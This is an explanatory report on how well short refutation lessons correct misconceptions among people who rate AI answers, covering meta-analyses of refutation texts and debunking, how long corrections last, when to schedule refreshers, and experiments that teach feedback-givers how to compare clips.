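Shtulman and Harrington describe research in which people with Alzheimer's disease tended to judge the sun and the wind to be alive, and flowers and trees not to be, as young children do. The patients were under no time pressure. The childhood idea may have survived for decades alongside the correct one, or the patients may have formed it again from the same appearances, since the sun seems to move and trees don't. The same two explanations could account for the delays in healthy adults.

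Under either explanation, a trainee's old belief can return. But the explanations differ for a misconception that nothing in daily life suggests, such as a rumour about a vaccine. If the rumour stays in memory, it could come back, but someone who had lost it would be unlikely to invent it again. In *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?*, Shtulman (2026) regards it as an open question when people store two rival accounts of something and when they combine everything into one.

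### Errors that people are sure about

In experiments on general knowledge, people corrected more of their confident errors than their hesitant ones, an effect psychologists call hypercorrection. Researchers asked people questions such as which river runs through Rome, had them rate their confidence, told them the right answer, and tested them again later. The usual explanation for hypercorrection is that people are surprised to be wrong about something they felt sure of, and so pay more attention to the answer.

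*Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions* (Van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues, 2015) tested for the same effect in 114 Dutch pupils aged about 14. The pupils judged statements based on 16 misconceptions, such as "The brightest stars are the largest stars", and rated their confidence. Half then read ordinary explanations, and the others read refutation texts, which also stated the misconception and said it was wrong. A week later, the pupils who had read refutation texts had corrected more of their confident misconceptions than the others had, but no more of those held with low confidence. The advantage was clearer on true-or-false questions than on open ones, so some pupils may have learned to reject the old claim without fully learning the correct explanation.

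This is encouraging for evaluators who are confidently wrong about an isolated fact, but it is less informative about beliefs that daily experience supports. Someone who learns that the Tiber runs through Rome won't keep seeing evidence for another river. Coats, however, feel warm every winter, and people still say "sunrise" even when they know that the Earth rotates. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that such perceptions and language sustain intuitive ideas.

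Surprise makes people notice a correction, but they may not accept it if the belief is tied to their identity. An evaluator who is certain that the MMR vaccine causes autism may be as surprised as the pupils were and still conclude that the trainer is wrong. Danielson and colleagues note that people with a negative attitude towards scientists may be less likely to revise their views on climate change. They also expect people who know more about a subject to be more committed to their misconceptions about it. A confidence rating doesn't distinguish beliefs tied to identity from other beliefs, since someone can be 100% sure of both an answer about a river and a belief that their friends and family share. Van Loon and colleagues themselves cite other research in which confident misconceptions resisted change.

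### An evaluator who passes the quiz

Suppose an evaluator thinks that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. A short lesson explains that the Earth's axis is tilted, which gives each hemisphere longer days and stronger sunlight in its summer. The evaluator then gets full marks on an untimed quiz with a direct question about what causes the seasons.

Later that day, the evaluator compares two AI answers about why Spain is hot in July. One is well written and says in passing that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. The other explains the tilt correctly but clumsily. The evaluator has less than a minute and is also thinking about tone and length. "Closer is warmer" comes to mind at once, the polished answer agrees with it, and the evaluator chooses that answer. The same person would explain the seasons correctly if asked about them again without a time limit.

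This is a prediction from the idea that old and new beliefs compete, and none of these studies tested it on AI answers. The nearest test is in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024), where 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter that explained the science and corrected a common misconception. On the quiz that followed, 85% of the students got all eight questions right. The students then judged new statements as quickly as they could. In the subject they had just studied, their accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92%, and the accuracy gap between these and intuitive statements shrank from 10 points to 4. The tutorial did not reduce the extra time students took to judge counterintuitive statements.

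Students in that experiment relapsed only occasionally. Almost all of them had passed the quiz, but they were still wrong about 8% of the time on counterintuitive statements, roughly twice as often as on intuitive ones. If evaluators choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer made errors at the same rates as the students, the logistic formula for reward models would score the correct answer 1.45 points higher before the lesson and 2.44 points higher after it. An 8% error rate would therefore weaken the training signal but not reverse it.

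Evaluators rating AI answers could relapse more often than these students, who judged one short claim at a time, knew which property to think about, and took the test straight after the tutorial. An evaluator may have to notice a false claim in the middle of a good paragraph, and people often miss such claims even when they know the correct fact. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although it was Noah who took them.

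Evaluators may also relapse less than the example assumes. In another experiment, Shtulman and Young showed 100 students pictures between the statements. Scientific diagrams improved accuracy, but everyday pictures meant to encourage the intuitive answer did not lower it compared with no pictures. A fluent wrong answer might therefore do less to revive an old belief than expected. Three experiments in Beucler's *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (2025) also challenge the view that people overcome the Moses error only by slowly correcting a first wrong answer, so some evaluators may get the seasons right even in a hurry.

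Researchers could test the prediction by asking trained and untrained evaluators to judge the same AI answers, with and without a time limit. If the old belief still competes with the lesson, time pressure should lower trained evaluators' accuracy more on answers about the seasons than on equally difficult answers where intuition and science agree, whereas the drop should be no larger if the lesson replaced the old belief.

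## How much a short lesson changes beliefs

Trainers can use a refutation text, the format that the Dutch pupils read, to state a misconception, say that it is wrong and explain the correct account in a few sentences. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives a three-sentence example: many people believe that the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species; this is not true; the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

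That example replaces an outdated fact. A text for evaluators would often have more to explain:

> On this project, a longer, more confident answer is not more likely to be right, though many people think it is. A language model can write several confident paragraphs about a court case that never happened, because it can describe a made-up case as fluently as a real one. Checking the claims is a better way to judge accuracy than going by length or tone.

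The second sentence has to be true. Longer answers may well be more accurate on some tasks, so the trainer should first compare length with accuracy on project answers that experts have checked.

The exact format of a correction may matter little as long as it contains the key information, according to *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021). Even an explanation may sometimes be unnecessary. The review *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues on neuromyths, which are popular false beliefs about the brain. Some participants read only the myth and the words "This statement is false", while others also read an explanation of about 56 words. Both versions reduced belief equally well, a result the review calls highly puzzling. But evaluators who are told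 only that length is a bad guide to quality still need the explanation to learn what to use instead.

### The average effect

Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies of refutation texts, with 294 effect sizes and 10,265 participants, in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments). People who read refutation texts did better on tests of accurate beliefs than people who read other texts on the same content, with an average effect size of 0.37 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.47). Ten of the studies also measured inaccurate beliefs, and refutation texts lowered these by 0.38. The participants were mostly students reading about science, not AI evaluators.

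With an effect size of 0.37, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 64% of the people who read the comparison text. If half of a vendor's evaluators pass a test after an ordinary lesson, about 64 out of 100 would pass the same test after a refutation text of average effectiveness. That is a useful gain from a sentence or two, but 36 would still fail.

Schroeder and Kucera found a similar average of 0.41 (0.30 to 0.51) in 44 comparisons with 3,869 people. They counted only tests of factual learning, not measures of belief or opinion. One check for unpublished results suggested that ten comparisons with weaker results might be missing, and adding estimates for these lowered the average to 0.28. Their other checks found little sign of this. The two teams searched much the same literature, so their similar averages are not independent confirmation.

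Both averages leave out part of a lesson's effect, because the control groups also had a lesson. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, for example, the control group read texts, averaging 177 words, that gave the right answer to each test question and an explanation. The refutation texts added a sentence about a common misconception, so comparing the two groups measures only the effect of that sentence.

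Suppose untrained evaluators score 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 16, those who read an ordinary text score 66, and those who read a refutation text score 72. A study comparing the refutation text with the ordinary text would find an effect size of 6/16, or about 0.37. Compared with no teaching, the refutation text would have an effect size of 12/16, or 0.75. The 66 is invented, and an ordinary text might teach much less than that about a misconception. But if it would have taught evaluators anything, a developer choosing between a refutation text and no training should expect a larger difference than 0.37.

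The type of test can also change the result. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, readers of refutation texts gave better explanations in their own words than readers of an ordinary text, but did not do clearly better on true-or-false questions. The Dutch pupils showed the opposite pattern, and Danielson and colleagues found no reliable difference between open and closed questions across their studies. A lesson may therefore help an evaluator explain why length is a poor guide without helping them choose between two answers, or the reverse.

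Refutation texts had no clear effect on attitudes. The average effect was 0.08, but it came from only seven studies, and its interval (−0.12 to 0.28) includes a modest benefit. An evaluator who learns from such a text that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism may therefore still be uneasy about an answer that recommends the vaccine.

### What to expect from one new course

The interval from 0.26 to 0.47 describes the average over many studies. A developer writing one course for one group of evaluators needs the *prediction interval*, which Danielson and colleagues report as −0.53 to 1.26. If the new course resembles the ones in the meta-analysis, its true effect should fall in this range about 95% of the time.

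At the top of the range, the average trained evaluator would do better than 90% of those who read an ordinary text, and at the bottom, better than only 30%. If the effects follow a bell curve that matches the interval, the refutation text has roughly a one in five chance of doing worse than the ordinary one. A worse result wouldn't necessarily mean that the refutation text strengthened the misconception, since both groups might have improved.

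It is hard to predict which courses will do well. Danielson and colleagues examined 26 features of the studies, including the readers' education, the length of the texts and the subject, and none clearly predicted the size of the effect. They suggest that the benefit may be modest but stable across settings, though the wide prediction interval doesn't fit well with "stable". They also acknowledge that there may have been too few studies to detect which features matter.

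Evaluators may take their training alone and online, but only four studies tested refutation texts outside a normal course and without supervision. The average effect was 0.24 when the researchers compared final scores, with an interval that included zero, and 0.58 when they compared improvement since a first test. With so few studies, either figure could be far from the truth.

A developer would therefore have to test its own course, and a small pilot would not be enough. It would need about 115 evaluators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.37, the average for refutation texts, at the 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, the result would most likely be inconclusive even if the course worked that well.

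### Why research on misinformation seemed to disagree

Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in their 2023 meta-analysis of experiments on correcting misinformation about science. They reported that attempts to debunk it were, on average, not successful. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect across 75 studies and 245 effect sizes was 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26. In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reran the original code on the original data and confirmed the main result, although they found discrepancies in some further checks.

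The disagreement is mostly about what the average measures. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100. Those who never saw the claim give it 20, those who saw it give it 60, and those who saw it and then read a correction give it 40. The correction lowered belief by 20 points, which is the *correction effect*. Belief is still 20 points higher than among people who never saw the claim, which is the *persistence effect*. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with the correction effects. In this example the average is zero, even though the correction removed half of the increase in belief.

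Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, make the same objection and say that about a third of the papers they checked cited the result as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

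Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to*, answer that they never said corrections had no effect. They use "debunking" to mean eliminating a false belief, not just weakening it, and a zero on their scale means that persistence and correction were equal. They combined the two effects partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. They calculate that the correction effect alone is 0.39.

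| Average | What the studies compared | Effect size (95% interval) | What zero would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danielson and colleagues, accurate beliefs | Refutation text and another text on the same content | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.47) | Refuting the misconception adds nothing |
| Schroeder and Kucera, factual learning | Refutation text and another text on the same content | 0.41 (0.30 to 0.51) | Refuting the misconception adds nothing |
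| Chan and Albarracín, correction effect | Belief with and without a correction, after misinformation | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) | The correction does nothing |
| Chan and Albarracín, combined effect | Correction effects averaged with reversed persistence effects | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26) | The correction removes about half of the damage |

A trainer who wants to know whether a correction is better than nothing needs the correction effect, and Butler and colleagues are right that the combined average doesn't show this. But the estimate of 0.39 for the correction effect may be too high, because Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers had left experiments with ineffective corrections unpublished. Persistence also matters, because an evaluator who still half believes a false claim may give distorted ratings. Simmons estimates the persistence effect at 0.39 as well, but warns against relying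 on any of these averages because the experiments differ so much. That warning also applies to the averages for refutation texts.

The nearly identical results in the first and third rows of the table don't show that the two methods work equally well, because refutation texts were compared with another accurate lesson and corrections were compared with no correction. The studies also measured different outcomes. Studies of refutation texts often test what students know about a subject, and a student can give the expected answer without believing it. Studies of corrections usually ask how far people accept a claim. In some of them, people first met the claim during the experiment, so their belief in it may have been only minutes old, like the beliefs about Elfie's cliffs.

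Politics may explain some of the rest. Chan and Albarracín found that corrections did especially badly on politically polarised subjects, whereas many refutation texts cover subjects such as forces or the seasons, on which few people hold partisan views. Danielson and colleagues expected a smaller effect on controversial subjects but did not find one (0.46, compared with 0.39 for the others). However, their controversial group included all texts on zoology, genetics and cognitive psychology as well as those on climate, so it is a poor test of political resistance. Neither average reliably predicts how evaluators would respond to a lesson about the 2020 election.

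### When the belief was never firm

Research on housing also raises doubt about whether people held the false belief in the first place. Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2025) surveyed people in US cities and suburbs for *The Folk Economics of Housing*, asking what would happen if their region gained a lot of new homes. Most economists expect prices and rents to fall. Elmendorf said in the American Economic Association interview *Housing supply skepticism* (2025) that only about 30% to 40% of respondents agreed, even though almost everyone understood that a shortage of new cars makes used cars more expensive.

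This looks like a widespread misconception that a short lesson could correct, and the same team tested several such lessons. One summarized research on how new homes free up older ones as people move. Another compared housing with the car market, and a third, an advocacy group's video of less than two minutes, compared it with a cruel game of musical chairs. The study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?* ("yes in my back yard"), gives effect sizes of 0.15 to 0.3 for understanding of the market and support for looser building rules. An effect of that size would put the average person who had the lesson ahead of 56% to 62% of those who had not. The video worked best, with effects two to three times those of typical economic information or political messages. None of the lessons significantly changed how many people wrote to their state lawmakers.

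Elmendorf considers the video's effect massive by the standards of such research, but not surprising, because people held their views so weakly. Respondents often contradicted themselves within a single survey. When some took another survey months or a year later, their answers about housing supply were about as consistent with their earlier ones as random answers would be.

A simple model of learning shows why weak views should move so easily. Suppose a person's estimate and the evidence in a lesson are 20 points apart, and the uncertainty about each follows a bell curve. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the estimate should move by

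20 × (variance of the person's view) / (variance of the person's view + variance of the evidence)

where variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures uncertainty. Someone who is as unsure of their own view as of the lesson should move 10 points. Someone whose view has a third of the standard deviation, and so a ninth of the variance, should move only 2. The same lesson can therefore have five times the effect on a person who has barely thought about the subject. People don't follow this formula exactly, and a direct test would check whether those with the least consistent answers moved the most.

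A belief this weak probably isn't stable enough to count as a misconception. Many respondents probably had no view until someone asked, like some of the evaluators who rated the same exchange inconsistently. Others may have had a reasonable argument in mind. Elmendorf points out that if people could move between regions at no cost, new housing in one region would attract newcomers and lower prices there only as much as it lowered them nationally. A trainer who marked every such answer wrong would be correcting some people who understood the problem.

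The respondents consistently held only one view across surveys, that developers and landlords are to blame for high prices. Trying to change that view with a two-minute video would be a harder test of short lessons than trying to change an answer they were making up on the spot.

The same distinction applies to evaluators who say that longer answers are more likely to be right. Some may have relied on that rule for years, while others may agree with it only because a questionnaire suggested it. A course that mainly helped people without a prior view could still produce a respectable average gain while leaving the firmest misconceptions in place. A trainer could separate the two groups by asking the question twice before the course, in different words and some days apart, and reporting gains separately for people whose answers matched. The Dutch pupils' results are encouraging for confident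 beliefs, but someone can be confident in an answer on one occasion and give a different one days later.

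## How long corrections last

An evaluator may work on a project for months after a half-hour course. The evidence for refutation texts is strongest on tests taken right after reading, and Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, describe the results of later tests as mixed. Some researchers found that most of the effect remained after months, while others found very little after 30 days. None of these researchers tested AI evaluators.

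### Measuring what is left

Durability is the share of a training effect that remains at a later test, measured against an untrained group. In the earlier example of a half-hour lesson about vaccines, the trained evaluators' lead over the untrained group fell from 8 points to 4 in two months, so half of the effect remained. Durability would have appeared to be two-thirds if judged by the trained evaluators' scores alone, because they kept 8 of the 12 points they had gained.

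The answer also depends on what the comparison group has seen. In an experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*, some people saw false claims followed by fact-checks, some saw only the claims, and some saw neither. The researchers tested belief in the claims either straight away or after a delay.

| Average belief in the false claims | Immediate test | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|
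| Claim and fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |
| Claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Neither (one test) | 4.29 | 4.29 |

People who saw the fact-check believed the claim less than people who saw only the claim, by 1.96 points at first and 1.24 later, so 63% of the effect remained. Compared with people who saw neither, the reduction shrank from 2.37 points to 0.47, so 20% remained. The first comparison applies to evaluators who will keep meeting the myth in AI answers whether or not anyone trains them, and the second to evaluators who would never have come across it without the training.

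An untrained group may also learn the truth without the course. If both groups score 72 after two months because everyone has read the same news, the measured effect is zero, even though the trained evaluators have forgotten nothing. A developer might reasonably conclude that the course was unnecessary, but not that the lesson had faded.

Dropout can hide forgetting. Suppose half of a trained group remembers the lesson and scores 80, while the other half has forgotten it and scores 60. The group's average is 70. If everyone who remembers returns for the later test, but only three in five of the others do, the average among those who return is 72.5. If an untrained group averages 64, the lesson appears to add 8.5 points instead of 6. This could easily happen on an AI project because vendors tend to stop giving work to evaluators who perform badly.

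With repeated testing, people may also work out which answers the researchers want and give those instead of what they believe. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* discusses the possibility that this tendency is strongest just after people read a refutation text and then fades. If so, people whose misconception seems to return after a month may have held it throughout.

### From one week to two years

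In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) asked people to rate their belief in myths and true statements. Participants then read explanations that refuted the myths and confirmed the facts, and rated everything again, either immediately or after a delay. Over one week, their increased belief in the facts lasted better than their reduced belief in the myths, particularly among older adults.

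The team suggests that familiarity lasts longer than memory for details. A correction has to repeat the myth, as in "the MMR vaccine does not cause autism", which makes the link between the vaccine and autism more familiar. Some weeks later, a person may recognise the link but forget that it was false. Forgetting the details of a true statement does no harm, because familiarity still leads to the right answer. However, on this account the difference between facts and myths should have been at least as large over three weeks, and it did not appear.

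Mason and Geller retested 95 undergraduates two weeks after they had read refutations of three science myths and ordinary explanations for three others, each 250 to 450 words long. Students accepted 61% of the refuted myths before reading, 21% straight afterwards and 29% two weeks later, so 80% of the initial fall of 40 percentage points remained. For the myths with ordinary explanations, the figures were 66%, 40% and 45%, and again about 80% of the fall remained. Refutation therefore reduced belief more at first, but about the same share of the reduction lasted. Every student read about every myth, so the experiment can't show how much belief would have fallen just from answering the same questions three times.

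The effects of COVID-19 fact-checks faded much faster in surveys of about 2,400 people in the United States and 3,100 in Great Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to read either four fact-checks of false claims, such as the claim that antibiotics cure the disease, or four unrelated articles. The fact-checks at first lowered the perceived accuracy of the false claims by about 30% in the American survey and 45% in the British one. By the next survey, some weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. They could rule out that more than about a quarter of the original effect remained in the United States, or more than about a third in Britain.

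Results after a month differ, even for similar myths. In *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020) gave 64 student teachers in Spain refutation texts on six myths about education, and used three other myths as a comparison. Reading the texts and answering the questionnaire took about 25 minutes. Belief in the refuted myths fell, but it was back at its starting level 30 days later, and the team concluded that the effect was short-lived. However, students then believed the refuted myths less than the other three, having believed both sets about equally at the start, so by that comparison part of the effect remained. Ferrero and several colleagues had earlier found the same fall and rise among practising teachers.

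By contrast, the very short corrections that Lithander and colleagues tested still lowered belief in brain myths a month later. Their participants were psychology students and members of the public, who may have had less reason than teachers to hold on to ideas about teaching.

Apart from research on training against general reasoning biases, fewer studies follow participants for two months or more. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory each explained the belief and their reasons for it to an AI model, which argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was no smaller two months later, but most participants still leaned towards their theory.

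A 15-hour online neuroscience course for teachers in Catalonia also had a lasting effect. *Tenacious educational neuromyths* (2022) reports that it greatly reduced belief in myths about the brain, compared with a control group, both shortly after the course and in the long term. According to the International Science Teaching Foundation's *Influence of neuromyths in the educational environment*, the later test came after three months, when some beliefs had partly returned. The foundation's director led the research, so a replication by another team would be useful.

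The longest follow-ups in the review of neuromyths come from university courses. Menz and colleagues gave student teachers either standard lectures or lectures that also refuted common misconceptions. Both reduced false beliefs at first, but only the gains from the refutation lectures lasted six months. Kowalski and Taylor combined refutation lectures with reading and discussion in an introductory psychology course, and found that the effect remained after 16 weeks and after two years. It is hard to know how much of the two-year result came from the original lecture, because students who went on to study more psychology would probably have met the correct account again.

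### What people said they would do

Ferrero and colleagues also asked the student teachers whether they intended to use or recommend teaching methods based on the myths. These intentions fell after the students read the texts and then rose again, but the pattern was not clearly different for methods based on the three myths that the texts did not mention. The study therefore provides no convincing evidence that the texts changed the students' intentions, though with only 64 students it could have missed a small effect.

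Practising teachers in the earlier study became more willing to use the methods during the month after reading the texts. The researchers had not asked about intentions beforehand, so they could not tell whether teachers were returning to their old intentions or becoming keener than before. In the second study, which did measure intentions at the start, intentions almost returned to their original level.

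For a developer, the equivalent question is whether training changes how evaluators rate AI answers. An evaluator might agree on a questionnaire that long answers are no more accurate than short ones, and still plan to reward length because doing so has always seemed to work. Asking evaluators how they intend to rate would be an easy first check, though their intentions may not predict their ratings.

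### Why some effects last and others fade

If longer training were the whole explanation, brief corrections should fade first. The results only partly fit that pattern.

| People and subject | Training | Last test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, science | One text for each myth | 2 weeks | About 80% of the fall in belief |
| American and British adults, COVID-19 | Four fact-checks | Some weeks | No detectable effect |
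| Student teachers, education | Six texts in one session | 30 days | Belief back at its starting level, but lower than for unrefuted myths |
| Students and the public, the brain | One to four sentences for each myth | 1 month | Belief still lower |
| Believers in conspiracy theories | One conversation with an AI model | 2 months | The full effect |
| Catalan teachers, the brain | 15-hour course | 3 months | A large effect, with some beliefs returning |
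| Student teachers, psychology | Refutation lectures | 6 months | Gains maintained |
| Psychology students, psychology | Refutation lecture, reading and discussion | 2 years | Gains maintained |

The courses have the best long-term record, but one-sentence corrections outlasted the much longer texts that Ferrero and colleagues used. The people, myths and tests also differed between studies, so we can't isolate the effect of dose from the table. That would take an experiment that assigns similar people to short and long versions of the same lesson and tests both groups months later.

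The conversations with AI suggest that responding to a person's own reasons for a belief may help. An evaluator who prefers long answers because a short one once left out a safety warning might not be persuaded by a general text about length. A tutor could explain that the short answer was worse because it lacked the warning, not because it was short. But the comparison group in that research talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, so the result doesn't show whether the effect of tailored arguments lasted longer than that of a good general text would have, or whether just discussing the belief helped.

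There is better evidence that memory matters. In the 2017 experiments, more detailed explanations led to longer-lasting changes in belief. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that corrections showing both the false and the true details, labelled as such, lasted better than corrections showing only one of them. Belief in the false headlines rose again in every group, but remained lower than belief in uncorrected headlines. So the format of a correction may matter more after a delay than on the day. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* similarly concludes from the work of Swire and colleagues that belief in myths returned most in the conditions where people remembered the corrections less well.

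Surprise may help people remember corrections. Each extra point of surprise on Mason and Geller's five-point scale was associated with almost three times the odds that a student had given up a myth right after reading, and almost twice the odds two weeks later. This fits the finding that people often correct their confident errors. But the researchers did not control who felt surprised, so careful reading could explain both the surprise and the better memory.

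The courses may have worked because students practiced, returning to a subject over several weeks. Mason and Geller believe their own students probably never thought about the topics between the two sessions. Evaluators might do better if they apply the correction every day, or worse if the same work repeatedly exposes them to the myth in fluent AI answers.

Student teachers in Ferrero's study reported receiving further information about the myths in 61% of their responses, and much of it contradicted the refutation texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, belief averaged 2.64 where the information agreed with the texts, 3.03 where it contradicted them, and 3.22 where students had received none. These figures don't show that contradicting information revived the myths, since belief was no higher among students who received it than among those who received nothing further. People may also notice and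 remember information that fits what they already think. Ferrero and colleagues cite a study in which refutation texts about physics, combined with demonstrations, still had an effect on student teachers after two months. They suggest that people may defer to experts more readily about nature than about education, where beliefs depend more on the culture of a community.

### When to repeat a lesson

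Suppose a course has an effect size of 0.5 on the day and 0.2 after 30 days, both measured against an untrained group. It has retained 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of its effect. To estimate when evaluators need a refresher, a developer has to assume something about the days in between. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same proportion every day:

effect after t days = 0.5 × e^(−kt)

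Setting this equal to 0.2 at 30 days gives k = ln(2.5)/30, or about 0.031, a loss of roughly 3% a day. Half of the effect disappears in ln(2)/k, or about 23 days. If the developer wants the effect to stay above 0.3, the refresher is due after ln(0.5/0.3)/k, or just under 17 days. On a six-week contract, that would mean refreshers around days 17 and 34, provided each one restores the full effect and the loss then continues at the same rate.

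Forgetting is often fast at first and slower later, which would change the schedule. A curve of the form 0.5 × (1 + t)^(−0.267) also starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.2 at 30 days:

| Days after the course | Effect with exponential decay | Effect with fast early forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

On the second curve, the effect falls below 0.3 after about six days, so a refresher on day 17 would come too late. After three months, however, almost five times as much of the effect remains on this curve as on the first. Two measurements are not enough to distinguish the curves, so a third test after about a week would be the most useful addition.

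Neither curve allows for sudden changes. A popular video repeating the vaccine myth could undo a correction in a day, and a news report debunking the myth could strengthen one. An average can also hide differences between evaluators. If 40% of them keep everything they learned and 60% lose it all, the average effect again falls to 40%, but only the second group needs a refresher. Some of the effect may also never fade. If Mason and Geller's 80% after two weeks reflected exponential decay, the half-life would be about 44 days, and only about 1/100,000 of the effect would remain after two years. Kowalski and Taylor's students kept far more than that, so either the loss levelled off or something renewed their learning.

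Sampling error is a more immediate problem. With 100 trained and 100 untrained evaluators, a measured effect of 0.2 has a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the course could have lost all of its effect or almost none. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would require about 770 people in each group. Few annotation projects are that large, so most developers would do better to treat a calculated date as a rough guide and keep testing.

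Some research supports refresher training. In 2025 Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with 11,759 people on "inoculation", which warns people in advance about misleading messages and teaches them how to recognise them. The effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of a game seemed to fade sooner. Boosters designed to strengthen memory helped restore the fading effects. The training prepared people for future misinformation, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about correcting a misconception that an evaluator already holds.

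The COVID-19 surveys were less encouraging. Some participants read the same fact-checks in two successive surveys. The second reading lowered belief in the false claims again, but the researchers found no sign that the first reading had made the second more effective. In the American survey, they also found no consistent effect seven months later, even among people who had read the fact-checks twice. Refreshers might therefore restore a correction without making it last longer, in which case evaluators would need them for as long as they worked on the subject.

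A developer could compare the options by randomly assigning trained evaluators to three groups. One would recall and explain the correction, one would reread it, and one would get no refresher. A fourth group of untrained evaluators would serve as a comparison. The developer would need to test all four groups some weeks after the refresher, because a test on the same day would show only that the refresher had reminded people of the right answer. The test should also include comparable questions on which evaluators hold no misconception, since their standards can drift even when their beliefs do not change.

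## Whether a corrected belief changes later judgements

An evaluator might remember a correction for months and still rate AI answers the same way as before. Similarly, the student teachers in Ferrero's study came to doubt myths about education but did not clearly change how they planned to teach.

### From the quiz to the job

Suppose a course uses the earlier refutation text about long answers, with its example of an invented court case. The table lists four possible results of the course, and those lower down are usually harder to achieve.

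| Outcome | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Restating the correction | Answers "false" when a quiz asks whether longer answers are more accurate |
| Applying it to a familiar case | Rejects a long answer about another invented court case in an end-of-course exercise |
| Applying it to a new case | Rejects a long, wrong answer about a medicine in the same exercise |
| Applying it unprompted at work | Rejects such an answer three weeks later, when nobody has mentioned length |

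A course can improve evaluators' quiz scores much more than their work, because the quiz prompts them to think about what they were taught. Suppose that, before a course on length, evaluators choose correctly in 50% of comparisons where the longer answer is wrong. After the course, they choose correctly in 90% of these comparisons when they think about length, and still in 50% when they don't. A quiz on length prompts them to think about it every time, so it shows a gain of 40 points. If they think about length in only one in five such comparisons at work, their accuracy there is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, a gain of 8 points.

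Even experts often fail to carry a skill from one subject to another. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge, as Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) point out in *Debiasing Decisions*.

### Teaching people how to choose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to testing such a course on people who give feedback to an AI system. They taught people a rule for comparing short clips of a vehicle driving across a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the drive. Learning from these comparisons requires an assumption about how people use the points, and the researchers trained people to match one of two such assumptions.

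Under *partial return*, people prefer the clip that earns more points, whatever might happen next. Under *regret*, they prefer the clip that gives up less of the best score the vehicle could have achieved. The paper illustrates the difference by comparing a clip that collects a coin with one that makes better progress towards the goal. For example, suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In clip A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the last move. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal and finds no coin.

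| | Clip A (coin) | Clip B (towards the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned in the clip (partial return) | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best final score still possible | −2 + 50 − 8 = 40 | −3 + 50 − 2 = 45 |
| Best score possible from the start | 45 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

Someone who follows partial return prefers A and, if the logistic formula describes their choices, picks it 73% of the time. Under the same formula, someone who follows regret prefers B and picks it more than 99% of the time. A method that assumes the wrong rule will therefore misinterpret their choices.

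The researchers randomly assigned people either to learn one of the rules or to join a control group that learned only how the game worked. Each group had ten people, and each person compared 50 pairs of clips. The trained groups learned to calculate the relevant score and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them. In a follow-up experiment, people had the same training but then judged clips from a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth and the points were different.

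In two other experiments, the researchers did not train people in either rule. In one, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. In the other, they changed only the question people answered about each pair.

| What the researchers did | Choices that fitted partial return (control → treated) | Choices that fitted regret (control → treated) |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score for each clip | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
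| Trained people, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Trained people, new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changed only the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Training in either rule changed people's choices in the original game, but only the training in partial return carried over to a new game. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and people had to learn the second game right after the first. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused in the new game, the group trained in regret averaged 2.4 and the group trained in partial return averaged 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to work out the score they had learned, although they agreed with their rule more than the partial return group did with theirs.

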